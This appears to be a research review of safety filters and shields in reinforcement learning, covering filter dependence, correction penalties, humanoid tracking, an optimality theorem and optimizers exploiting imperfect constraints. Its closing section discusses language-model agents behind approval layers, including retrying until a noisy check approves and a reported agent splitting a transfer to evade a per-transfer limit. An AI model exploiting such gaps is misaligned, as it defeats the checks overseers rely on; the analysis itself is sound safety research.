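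| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input-rate norm | Training steps outside limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8 |
| No filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0 |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23 |
| With filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22 |
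| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| With filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22 |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it cut the return from 222.1 to 200.2. Some loss is unavoidable, because the unfiltered policy collected part of its reward outside the limits. But the best policy trained with the filter reached a return of 214.1 within the same limits, so about two-thirds of the loss came from training without the filter. The policy trained with the filter also had an input-rate norm less than half that of the other policy.

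The advantage of training with the filter nearly disappears against a policy trained without it but penalized for violations. With a penalty of 0.1, the penalized policy earned an average of 210.3 behind the filter, compared with 214.1 for the policy trained with the filter. That difference is small next to the reported spread of about 14 around each average, and the penalized policy also flew more smoothly. Performance behind the filter seems to have depended mostly on the policy having learned about the limits in some way.

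Training with the filter had a clearer effect on safety during training. The drone was outside its limits on about 0.2 percent of steps, compared with at least 67 percent for the policies trained without the filter. The remaining violations occurred because the filter could relax its limits slightly when it found no solution. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policy trained with it needed about 40 percent as many steps to reach a return of 200, which matters more when training runs on a real machine.

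Flights with a real Crazyflie gave similar results. Each policy flew five times behind the filter, and the maximum return was 375. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty earned 263.5, and the best policy trained with the filter earned 316.1, 20 percent more. A policy trained without the filter but with a violation penalty of 1 earned 311.7, and its input-rate norm was lower than that of the best filter-trained policy (143.8 compared with 199.9). Raising the correction penalty from 1 to 10 reduced the filter-trained policy's norm to 154.0 but also lowered its return to 305.5.

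### Why a policy comes to depend on its filter

Two policies that scored over 210 with the filter scored 11.2 and 31.2 without it. They had learned to control the drone and filter together, so the actions they proposed worked poorly on the drone alone.

In the wall example, with α = 2 and a distance of 0.25 to the wall, the filter allows a speed of at most 0.5. It reduces proposed speeds of 0.6, 1 and 50 to 0.5, so the point moves the same way and earns the same reward in each case. The task reward therefore does not favor proposing 0.6 over 50. Without the filter, a point moving at speed 50 would reach the wall in 0.005 time units.

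When a filter picks the nearest safe action, all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set lead to the same executed action, and so to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Aliasing can slow training with the filter, because if all the actions a policy tries in some state lie on one such line, their rewards don't show which direction the safe actions are in.

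Dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter always runs, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume. It becomes dangerous if the filter can fail, for example when its optimization finds no solution or it loses the measurements it needs. The policy then controls the machine alone, although training never tested the actions it proposes.

### What a correction penalty changes

A correction penalty breaks the tie between proposals that lead to the same action. In the wall example, a proposal of 0.5 incurs no penalty, 0.6 a small one and 50 a very large one, although all three earn the same task reward.

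In principle, penalizing corrections doesn't reduce the best achievable task reward. If a policy is changed to propose the actions that the filter would have executed, the machine behaves exactly as before and the penalty is zero. The best policy under the penalty therefore never needs correcting.

This argument holds only if the policy can propose exactly the right action. During training, policies usually add random noise to their actions in order to explore, so a policy whose average proposal is at the limit will exceed it half the time and be penalized. Suppose that the noise in the wall example is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.5, and the reward equals the executed speed. The table shows how the best average proposal then depends on the penalty weight. The last two columns assume that the noise stops after training.

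| Penalty weight | Best average proposal | Average executed speed in training | Speed afterwards, with filter | Speed afterwards, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6.3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a low weight, the policy proposes more than the limit and relies on the filter, while a high weight removes the need for the filter but makes the policy move more slowly than it safely could. The drone results follow the same pattern. Policies trained with penalties of 0.1 and 1 depended on the filter, a penalty of 10 removed the dependence on average, and a penalty of 100 lowered the filtered return to 202.4.

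Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that every policy they tested, even the one with a penalty of 10, broke the limits once they removed the filter, although higher penalties led to fewer violations. The policy with a penalty of 10 had an average return of 210.7 with and without the filter, but the spread was 14.0 with it and 50.0 without it.

Whether a penalty helps also depends on how close the task requires the agent to be to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues compared four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each method. For policies that sample actions from a learned distribution, a correction penalty clearly improved performance at balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the target state is in the middle of the safe set. It helped slightly with managing a building's energy use, and slightly reduced performance in a navigation task where the shortest safe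 path runs close to obstacles. Even when a penalty helps, its weight needs careful tuning, because larger weights could make the pendulum policy much worse.

A related method adds the distance between the proposed and the filtered action directly to the policy's training loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot. This loss counts only the current correction, whereas a penalty in the reward also counts the later corrections that an action makes necessary. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the loss can therefore push proposed actions to the edge of the set of safe actions but not into its interior. They found this enough for navigation, where the best safe actions are usually on the edge, but a learned estimate of future penalties worked better for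 balancing.

### Humanoid robots and constraints they cannot observe

A humanoid robot can react badly to a correction in more ways than a small drone, because it also has to keep its balance, and a filter that protects its hand or torso can disturb the rest of its body. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studies this with two existing tracking policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, each followed by a barrier filter. A tracking policy receives a reference motion, for instance from a person operating the robot remotely, and computes the joint commands to reproduce it. The paper identifies three kinds of mismatch between the policies and the filter.

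The dynamics mismatch arises because the filter changes how the robot responds to commands. In one simulation, a correction that kept the torso away from an obstacle made the robot bend sharply forward and raise a knee. While it was recovering, its hand met a second constraint, so the filter changed the recovery movements too. This sequence did not occur in the unfiltered robot.

The objectives of the filter and the tracker conflict when the reference passes through an obstacle. The filter holds the hand outside the obstacle, which leaves a tracking error, and the tracker responds by reaching forward again. With one tracker, this conflict produced violent oscillations, and the robot pushed the obstacle out of place.

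The third mismatch is that the filter has the obstacle's position and the tracker doesn't. If the obstacle is slightly to the left of the hand's path in one scene and slightly to the right in another, the tracker proposes the same action in both until the filter intervenes. Penalizing corrections encourages the tracker to avoid the obstacle but doesn't indicate which way to move.

Mohnot and colleagues' method, CoFiT (Constrained Filter-aware Tuning), continues training an existing tracker with the filter switched on. The tracker receives a short description of the constraint with the smallest h, including the value of h, how fast h is changing, and the barrier condition written in terms of the tracker's own actions. The filter has already computed most of this, so the description adds little computation. The tracker also receives a history of these descriptions and of the filter's corrections.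 Its reward includes penalties for large corrections, for proposals that fail the barrier condition, and for any slack in the filter's conditions.

Mohnot and colleagues chose this design after comparing 29 versions in simulated scenes with spherical obstacles. The barrier condition has two parts, a direction in action space and a margin. Giving the tracker only one part worked no better than giving it no information about the constraint, but giving it both greatly reduced violations. Giving it both also worked better than giving it the exact positions of all the obstacles, perhaps because the condition already relates the obstacle to the tracker's actions. Most of the benefit from the added rewards came from the penalty on the size of the correction.

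The next tests of the method used simulated household scenes where obstacles could overlap the reference motion. The filter was on in every test, and every version in the table except the first was also trained with it. Tracking error is the average distance of selected body points from the reference.

| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation (%) | TWIST2: tracking error (cm) | SONIC: time in violation (%) | SONIC: tracking error (cm) |
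|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75 | 4.08 | 20.45 | 7.11 |
| With the filter only | 19.31 | 3.77 | 14.20 | 12.63 |
| With added penalties | 15.48 | 5.45 | 13.38 | 13.57 |
| With constraint information | 5.01 | 3.54 | 12.40 | 12.53 |
| CoFiT (both) | 1.71 | 4.33 | 11.27 | 13.07 |

Training with the filter helped both trackers, but it cut TWIST2's time in violation by less than a fifth. Adding the constraint information removed most of the rest, without any penalty for corrections. SONIC improved much less, and its tracking error nearly doubled. Most of that increase appeared after training with the filter alone. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that the cause is SONIC's lack of feedback about its position in the room, but they have not tested this. Some extra error is also unavoidable when the reference runs through an obstacle.

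In the hardware trials, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to follow a reaching motion that entered a protected region around a basketball. The filter was on in every trial. With TWIST2, the operators had to stop five of the ten baseline trials because the robot was thrashing violently, but none of the ten CoFiT trials. If the two versions were equally likely to need a stop, all five stops would fall in the same group only about 3 percent of the time. The average time in violation was 46.9 percent for the baseline and 8.1 percent for CoFiT.

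With SONIC, no trial in either group had to be stopped. CoFiT reduced the time in violation from 7.6 to 5.2 percent but increased the tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. The severe failures therefore depended on the tracker as well as on the lack of training with the filter.

The baseline in these trials was a tracker given the same amount of further training without the filter. The trials therefore support CoFiT as a whole but don't separate the effects of practice, information and penalties. The filter was also imperfect because it held each action between updates, relied on an uncertain model and could relax its conditions, so Mohnot and colleagues measure violations and do not claim an unconditional guarantee.

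### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the most precise version of the claim that safety and performance can be designed separately. Its theorem compares two problems. In one, an agent must maximize its expected discounted reward while keeping its probability of ever failing at zero. In the other, the agent may propose any action, but a filter checks each one before the system executes it.

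The filter must be perfect in the sense given earlier, blocking only actions that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The theorem also assumes that all training runs start in this set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time.

Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy's expected reward in the filtered problem is within ε of the best possible, then running that policy with the same filter after training gives an expected reward within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

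The last result follows from comparing the choices available in each state. A policy behind a perfect filter can have any safe action executed by proposing it, and whatever else it proposes, the filter executes a safe action. The system can therefore execute exactly the safe actions, the same ones that are open to the agent in the problem without a filter. In both problems, the best achievable value V* satisfies

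V*(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] }

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This equation has only one bounded solution, so the best value is the same in both problems. A policy with its filter also moves the system the same way whether the filter counts as part of the environment or part of the policy.

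The experiments use a simulated two-wheeled car from the standard Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it follows a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The car's observations have 40 or more dimensions, too many to compute a perfect filter exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate which states are safe and to supply a fallback action. One filter relied on this estimate alone. Another simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the proposal only if the car could then stop safely.

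Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter ended with returns that matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, policies trained with the simulating filter learned faster and reached higher returns than all the others.

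These results support the advice to train and deploy with the same permissive filter. They don't test the theorem's conclusion directly, because nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks and neither filter was perfect. In the circle task, the choice of filter also affected how well the policy performed at the end of training.

### Which failures the theorem excludes

The theorem excludes some of the traps described earlier. In the disc example with rates of 1 and 6, the point stops at (3, 0), although it could safely go around the obstacle. If the reward makes the trip worthwhile, stopping there is not optimal, so a policy that has finished learning behind a perfect filter won't stop there. The same holds for endless circling when a safe route to the goal exists. Unlike the joint tuning of linear controllers and filters, the theorem doesn't limit the policy to a particular form.

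Whether a policy learns to leave a dead end depends on the reward, however. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step while it stands still in a dead end, and 1.5 per step during a detour of n steps, with no penalty once it reaches its goal. With discount factor γ, the total discounted penalty is 1/(1 − γ) for standing still forever and 1.5(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) for the detour. The detour's penalty is lower only if γⁿ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the car experiments, the detour can take at most 109 steps. If the only safe route is longer, the optimal policy is to stand still forever.

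Similarly, the theorem rules out chattering only where it lowers reward. The drone's reward depended only on its distance from the reference, so jerky inputs lowered it only if they made the tracking worse. Boundary-hugging also remains possible.

The theorem also places no restriction on what the policy proposes. A policy that always proposes a speed of 50 toward the wall can be optimal behind the filter. The drone policy that earned 214.1 with its filter and 31.2 without it does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies only if the same filter is used after training.

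### Which failures it leaves

The theorem does not cover a filter added after training, because the policy never learned to act on the filtered system. The loss of 21.9 points on the simulated drone and the stopped humanoid trials both involved filters added this way. Filters are often attractive because engineers can add a new constraint without retraining the policy, but the theorem does not guarantee performance when they do so.

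The theorem also assumes that the policy can base its actions on the full state, including the position of every relevant obstacle. The humanoid trackers lacked this information, so even perfect training behind the filter could only have found the best policy for a tracker that can't observe the obstacles. This probably explains why TWIST2 gained so much more from the constraint information than from training with the filter alone.

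When a filter is overcautious, training can find the best behaviour it permits but can't recover the safe behaviour it forbids. Even the ordinary barrier filter is too cautious in the wall example, because the point has no momentum and could safely move at full speed until it touched the wall. At speed 1 it would be within 0.01 of the wall after 0.99 time units, but under the filter with α = 2, any policy needs at least 2.46.

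Ju and colleagues found a similar loss of performance in simulation. Their filter for a four-legged robot uses a network that predicts whether the robot will avoid failure for a given number of steps. A longer horizon lets the filter respond earlier to a stumble that would lead to a fall. They trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. With 50 steps, the filter intervened more often and returns fell, and under some conditions the robot also completed fewer runs. The policy had trained with the filter throughout, so this training did not eliminate the loss. Predictions over a longer horizon are also harder to learn, so part of the loss may have come from inaccurate predictions rather than caution.

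The remaining problem is unfinished learning. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and the theorem doesn't bound how long an algorithm needs to make ε small. The convergence results cited in its proof, such as the one for Q-learning with a table of values, don't cover the large neural networks that most robots use. A trap could also slow learning, since an agent that keeps stopping in the same place collects little experience of the way around. A policy that stalls behind a permissive filter may therefore need only more training or better exploration.

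### Training so that the filter can be removed

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite aim from the theorem, using a filter during training so that the robot can do without one afterwards. It avoids relying on a filter after training because humanoid robots have little computing time to spare in each control cycle, and because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter less reliable.

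During training, a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions. The reward includes two safety terms, both based on the action the policy proposed. The first penalizes any violation of the barrier condition in proportion to its size. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction but never exceeds 1 before weighting, so a few very bad proposals can't dominate the learning.

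Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a task much like the disc example, in which a point must reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the point reached the goal without a collision.

| Trained with | Success with the filter afterwards (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
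| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

With the filter on, the safety reward made almost no difference, which agrees with the theorem that training behind the filter is enough. When the policies ran without the filter, the safety reward raised success from 38.7 to 92.7 percent. The policy trained behind the filter without this reward did even worse alone than one trained with no safety measures, presumably because its training had never included the results of its unsafe proposals.

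The table also suggests that the policy's ability to stay safe by itself came mostly from the safety reward, not the training filter. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is within the chance variation of 1,000 tests. The filter did prevent collisions during training and make learning faster, and it helped more when random disturbances affected the motion. Policies trained and tested with disturbances succeeded in 91.7 percent of environments when trained with both the reward and the filter, and in 87.6 percent when trained with only the reward.

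Even the policy trained with both measures failed in 7.3 percent of environments without the filter, compared with 1.0 percent with it. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on h, with an error that vanishes as the time step shrinks, for a simple system whose controller meets the barrier condition in every state. No such proof covers the learned policy alone, because its proposed actions are not guaranteed to meet the condition.

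Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with this method and ran it without a filter. The robot changed speed to avoid obstacles when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the safety measures caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations show that a robot can learn to respect a constraint in the real world, but they don't include failure rates for the hardware. For a machine that must almost never fail, the simulated results support keeping the filter on and using the correction penalty as a backup in case the filter stops working.

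## Optimizing against an imperfect safety constraint

The separation theorem assumes that the filter enforces the true safe set. In practice, engineers measure, model or learn that set with some error. A policy trained behind the filter learns to do as well as it can within this approximate set, including where the set is wrong.

This suggests that filtering may only change where an optimizer goes wrong. Reward often rises toward the edge of the safe set, so an agent that pursues reward moves there. The filter enforces only its stated constraint, which permits some unsafe states near the edge, and nothing else keeps the agent out of them. The agent then spends its time where the stated and true safe sets differ.

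A perfect optimizer ends up in an unsafe state if the constraint wrongly permits one that earns more reward than every safe state it permits. Even a tiny wrongly permitted region is enough if it contains the highest reward, so a low average error gives little assurance of safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews learned models that predict the consequences of actions and likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety.

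### A limit set slightly too high

Suppose a robot arm can safely extend to a distance of 1, but its filter permits 1.05. The unsafe positions between the two limits make up 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 percent, of the permitted range. If the arm's positions are spread evenly over that range, it is in an unsafe position 4.8 percent of the time, but a controller that maximizes distance keeps it in one all the time.

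Weaker optimization gives results in between. If the arm is at distance x with probability proportional to e^(βx), a larger β means a stronger preference for distance.

| β | Share of time in the bad strip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 92% |
| no limit | 100% |

Randomly sampling the permitted positions would show that 95 percent of them are safe, whichever controller the arm used, but the filter is much less safe when the controller is a strong optimizer.

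The direction of the error also matters. A filter with its limit at 0.95 would never let the arm do harm and would reduce its reach by only 0.05. If the task were best done at a distance of 0.8, a perfect optimizer would stay there and never enter the strip, so it would be safer than the arm whose positions are spread evenly.

### Choosing among many estimates

Selection can cause harm even if the estimated limits are correct on average. Suppose the arm can extend in any of 100 directions, each with a true limit of 1. The filter's estimate of each limit has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the controller picks a direction at random and extends to the estimated limit, it overshoots half the time, but its average error is zero.

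If the agent instead picks the direction with the longest permitted reach, it selects the largest of 100 errors. This error averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the arm overshoots the true limit by about 0.125 on average and almost never stays within it. The average overshoot is 0.077 with 10 directions and 0.162 with 1,000.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces this effect, called the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value favours overestimated options. Strong optimization also moves the agent away from regions where the estimates are reliable, which makes the errors larger.

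The effect is strongest when the true limits are nearly equal, because the errors then largely determine which estimate is longest. If the true limits varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the longest estimate would usually belong to a direction with a long true reach, and the average overshoot would fall to about 0.012. The effect also depends on the errors being independent. If all 100 estimates shared one error, choosing the longest would not increase that error.

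### How often the premises hold

Reward doesn't always increase toward the boundary of the safety constraint. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine with limited oxygen rescues divers. One safety rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver aboard, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. Good play mostly follows this rule anyway, so even an agent trained without it rarely broke it.

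Learning algorithms also don't always reach the constraint boundary when doing so would increase reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability of excessive cost to 2 percent, but enforces this through a cautious upper bound on that probability, which makes the limit stricter. In two of three simulated tasks, all 60 training runs reached and settled beyond the stricter limit. In the third, 22 of 30 runs settled inside it, with less reward than it allowed. Because the bound was cautious, 82 of the 90 runs stayed below the actual limit of 2 percent.

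By construction, a filter enforces only what its constraint covers, and how much an omission matters depends on what is missing. Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps ahead their shields look. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of its runs ended in a violation, the same as without a shield. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead or more, there were no violations, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, with rewards near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1 to 1.5 percent and the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

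Not every error in an estimated safe set gives the optimizer something to exploit. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that samples many candidate plans and refines the best ones. When noise was added to the measured distances, the planner stayed so far from the obstacle that it never reached its goal. The same happened when the distances came from a neural network trained on only half of the workspace. When the distances were exact but the planner's model had the wrong speed, the planner repeatedly broke every constraint.

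The caution may arise because a plan has to pass a check at every step. If the noise is independent at each check, a plan that stays one standard deviation inside the limit passes a single check 84 percent of the time but passes 20 in a row only about 3 percent. But in the example with 100 directions, each error is fixed and the controller needs only one generous estimate.

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) also found random errors harmless in a task of choosing strategies under a limit on the risk of high costs. Errors of up to 30 percent that averaged zero caused no violations, but consistent underestimates of cost did.

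| Costs underestimated by | Violations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

Such a bias can arise naturally, because in past data the units in the worst condition often received the most intervention. However, the overall bias did not reliably predict whether the chosen strategies would break the limit. One predictor fitted to data had an overall bias within the range that had looked harmless, but the strategies chosen with it still broke the limit.

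An optimizer exploits a constraint's errors if they allow unsafe actions, persist long enough to be found, and occur where reward is high.

### What learned filters get wrong

Learned filters usually have no guarantee against such errors. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prove that their filter keeps the system safe if it uses the optimal value function, but acknowledge that the guarantee is lost if the function is learned imperfectly. *FAITH* (2026) also distinguishes the ideal filter covered by its safety lemma from the learned filter that runs in practice. It trains the task policy behind the filter with no safety term in the reward, so if the filter wrongly permits an action, nothing else in the objective discourages that action.

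Errors are especially likely outside the training data, and a filter can push the system there because its corrections lead to states that the recorded controllers never visited. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) propose training the filter to give unfamiliar states low safety scores h, so that it steers away from them. For each safe state in the data, they sample random actions, predict where each would lead, and lower h at those predicted states.

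They compared this conservative filter with an ordinary learned one. In the Swimmer task, a simulated robot receives reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. An average cost below 1 counts as safe. In the navigation task, the agent's only input is an overhead image. The table averages results over five controllers for Swimmer and two imitation-trained controllers for navigation.

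| Filter | Swimmer: cost | Swimmer: reward | Navigation: runs with a collision (%) | Navigation: runs reaching the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.32 | 29 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 2.34 | 0.26 | 11 | 73 |
| Conservative | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0 | 90 |

In Swimmer, the ordinary filter made the robot less safe than no filter. Most of the increase in cost came from two of the five controllers, and the increase varied widely between trained copies of the filter. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that filtering may have moved this robot further from its training data than it moved the robots in other tasks. The conservative filter did much better, although one controller still exceeded the safe cost when using it.

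The controllers in these tests were not trained behind the filter, so the results show that learned filters make errors, but not that policies learn to exploit those errors. The car experiment in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* comes closer to testing this, because its policies were trained behind imperfect filters. One of those filters still allowed no violations, so an imperfect filter can withstand at least some optimization.

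When the filter and the policy learn together, early mistakes can persist. Goodall and Belardinelli note that a shield may wrongly allow unsafe actions at first, and the policy may then learn that they yield high rewards. Once the shield improves and blocks those actions, the policy can get stuck proposing them, as earlier work observed in robotics tasks. Many methods credit the proposed action with the backup action's reward, which doesn't correct this. RECREG instead assigns every rejected action a value of zero. Because it also requires rewards to be nonnegative, a rejected action can never look better than a permitted one.

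Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under further conditions, the policy converges to the best one the shield's limits allow. Two of these conditions are that the agent starts in states from which the backup policy is safe enough, and that every unacceptable risk shows up within some finite number of steps. The proof covers only problems small enough for their states and actions to fit in a table, so it doesn't apply to the neural networks they used for Seaquest.

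The policy can also bias the data from which a shield learns. Brorholt and colleagues found that agents visited profitable states more often, so the shield's estimates for those states became more precise. Because a cautious shield assumes the worst about rarely visited states, the profitable ones then seemed safer by comparison. In a simulated aircraft task, cautious shields did not always produce safer policies, because they kept the agent on a familiar route and away from a barely explored one that might have been safer.

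### How far the remedies help

A safety margin works well if the designer knows how large the error can be. In the example with a single limit, a margin of 0.05 removes the bad strip completely. With 100 directions, the margin has to account for how the controller chooses among them. A margin of 0.082 would keep a randomly chosen direction within its true limit 95 percent of the time. If the controller picks the direction with the longest permitted reach, the same margin fails in 99.4 percent of cases, and the designer needs a margin of about 0.164 to restore 95 percent safety.

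A new, independent estimate of the chosen direction would make the smaller margin sufficient again, because its error did not influence the controller's choice. This benefit disappears if the controller can keep requesting estimates until one overstates how safe the direction is.

In general, the error must be bounded wherever the optimizer might go. The guarantee for the version of RECREG that learns a model requires accuracy for every state and action, so the agent must try every action in every state many times. That isn't feasible for most robots, and some of those trials would be dangerous.

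Sue and colleagues instead raise the safety score that an action needs in order to pass. This kept their systems safe in tests despite errors in the learned scores. But a higher threshold doesn't help at a dangerous state whose score is wrong by more than the increase. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) bases the switch to the safe policy partly on the filter's prediction errors, both in familiar states and in states outside the training data.

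Unlike a uniform margin, conservative estimates add the most caution where data are scarce. Tabbara and Sibai's results support this approach, but the aircraft task shows that it can also trap an agent on a mediocre route.

A penalty on corrections doesn't discourage unsafe actions that the filter wrongly permits, because the filter leaves them unchanged and the penalty is zero. RECREG's rule has the same limitation until the shield detects the danger. A heavy correction penalty can help by accident, because it keeps a policy that explores with random noise some distance inside the filter's limit. With the noise and the heaviest penalty from the earlier example, the arm would stay at 0.95 after training, which is safe.

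Progress requirements prevent an agent from satisfying the safety constraint by standing still, but they can make a misstated limit more dangerous. If the arm must reach an object at 1.03 and the filter's limit is wrongly set at 1.05, the task looks feasible even though every action that completes it is unsafe. With the correct limit, the progress requirement would conflict with the safety constraint, and the designer would learn before the arm moved that the task had no safe solution.

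### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. The AI system does not have to be interpretable, because the guarantee comes from checking its behaviour or its outputs.

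A barrier filter has the same structure on a small scale. The equations of motion are the world model, the condition h ≥ 0 is the specification, and the invariance theorem provides the proof. The proof shows that the modelled system stays safe from any safe start, whatever the controller proposes, which no amount of testing could show. In an interview published by ARIA, the British research agency that funds his programme, Dalrymple argues that an AI system would also find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in all cases (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

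The proof doesn't cover whether the model is right, whether the specification expresses what people want, or anything that both leave out. A verifier could correctly prove that the arm never extends beyond 1.05, and the proof wouldn't show that the true limit is 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that proxies for concepts such as harm may work in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes against them, which is known as Goodhart's law. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate to constrain a system with strong planning abilities. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could still be correct, because the attackers searched for and found a weakness outside the model.

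Their proposal includes several safeguards:

- **Uncertainty in the world model.** If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. The value of ε has to hold for the states the system actually reaches, so an error rate measured in ordinary operation may be too low for a strong optimizer.
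- **Conservative specifications.** These are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, and they have the same benefits and costs as a safety margin.
- **Monitoring with a backup.** A monitor looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trusted backup controller takes over if it finds any. This can catch a wrong model. If the model is right and only the specification is wrong, every prediction comes true and the monitor has nothing to detect.
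- **Limited time horizons.** The system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes verification easier, but the experiment with the two roads shows that danger can lie just beyond the horizon. The proof should therefore also establish that the system can still reach the safe mode when the period ends.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer the approach to testing alone, because outsiders can inspect and challenge written assumptions. But they may not find the mistaken ones before an optimizer exploits them.

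Later work has made this inspection a main task. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time to put powerful AI behind such verified gatekeepers. The programme now focuses on verification tools and on applications, starting with cybersecurity.

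A proof of invariance doesn't establish progress either, but a specification under the proposal can include reaching a goal, because Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour. Ammann's plan lists certificates showing that a system will reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. It also aims to certify the main controller, monitor and backup together against both performance and safety requirements.

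### Software agents behind an approval layer

Many language-model agents act through tools, and a separate program may approve or block each action. The theorems about barrier filters don't cover such systems, so extending the argument to them is an inference. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the program consistently approves some actions its designers would have refused, the agent should come to favour those actions, but only if they help with the task and the agent tries enough alternatives to find them.

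Random mistakes could also matter if the agent can resubmit a request. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly approved, 50 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A noisy check therefore becomes more lenient when one success is enough, and stricter when a plan must pass it many times.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave agents running on older open-weight models a tool for bank transfers, a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to get around the limit. In one example, an agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000. A check on single transfers would have approved both, which is the kind of gap an agent could exploit. The agents had not trained against such a check, so the experiment doesn't test whether optimization makes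 this behaviour more common. A direct test would measure how often the check wrongly approves an agent's actions before and after the agent trains with the check in place.
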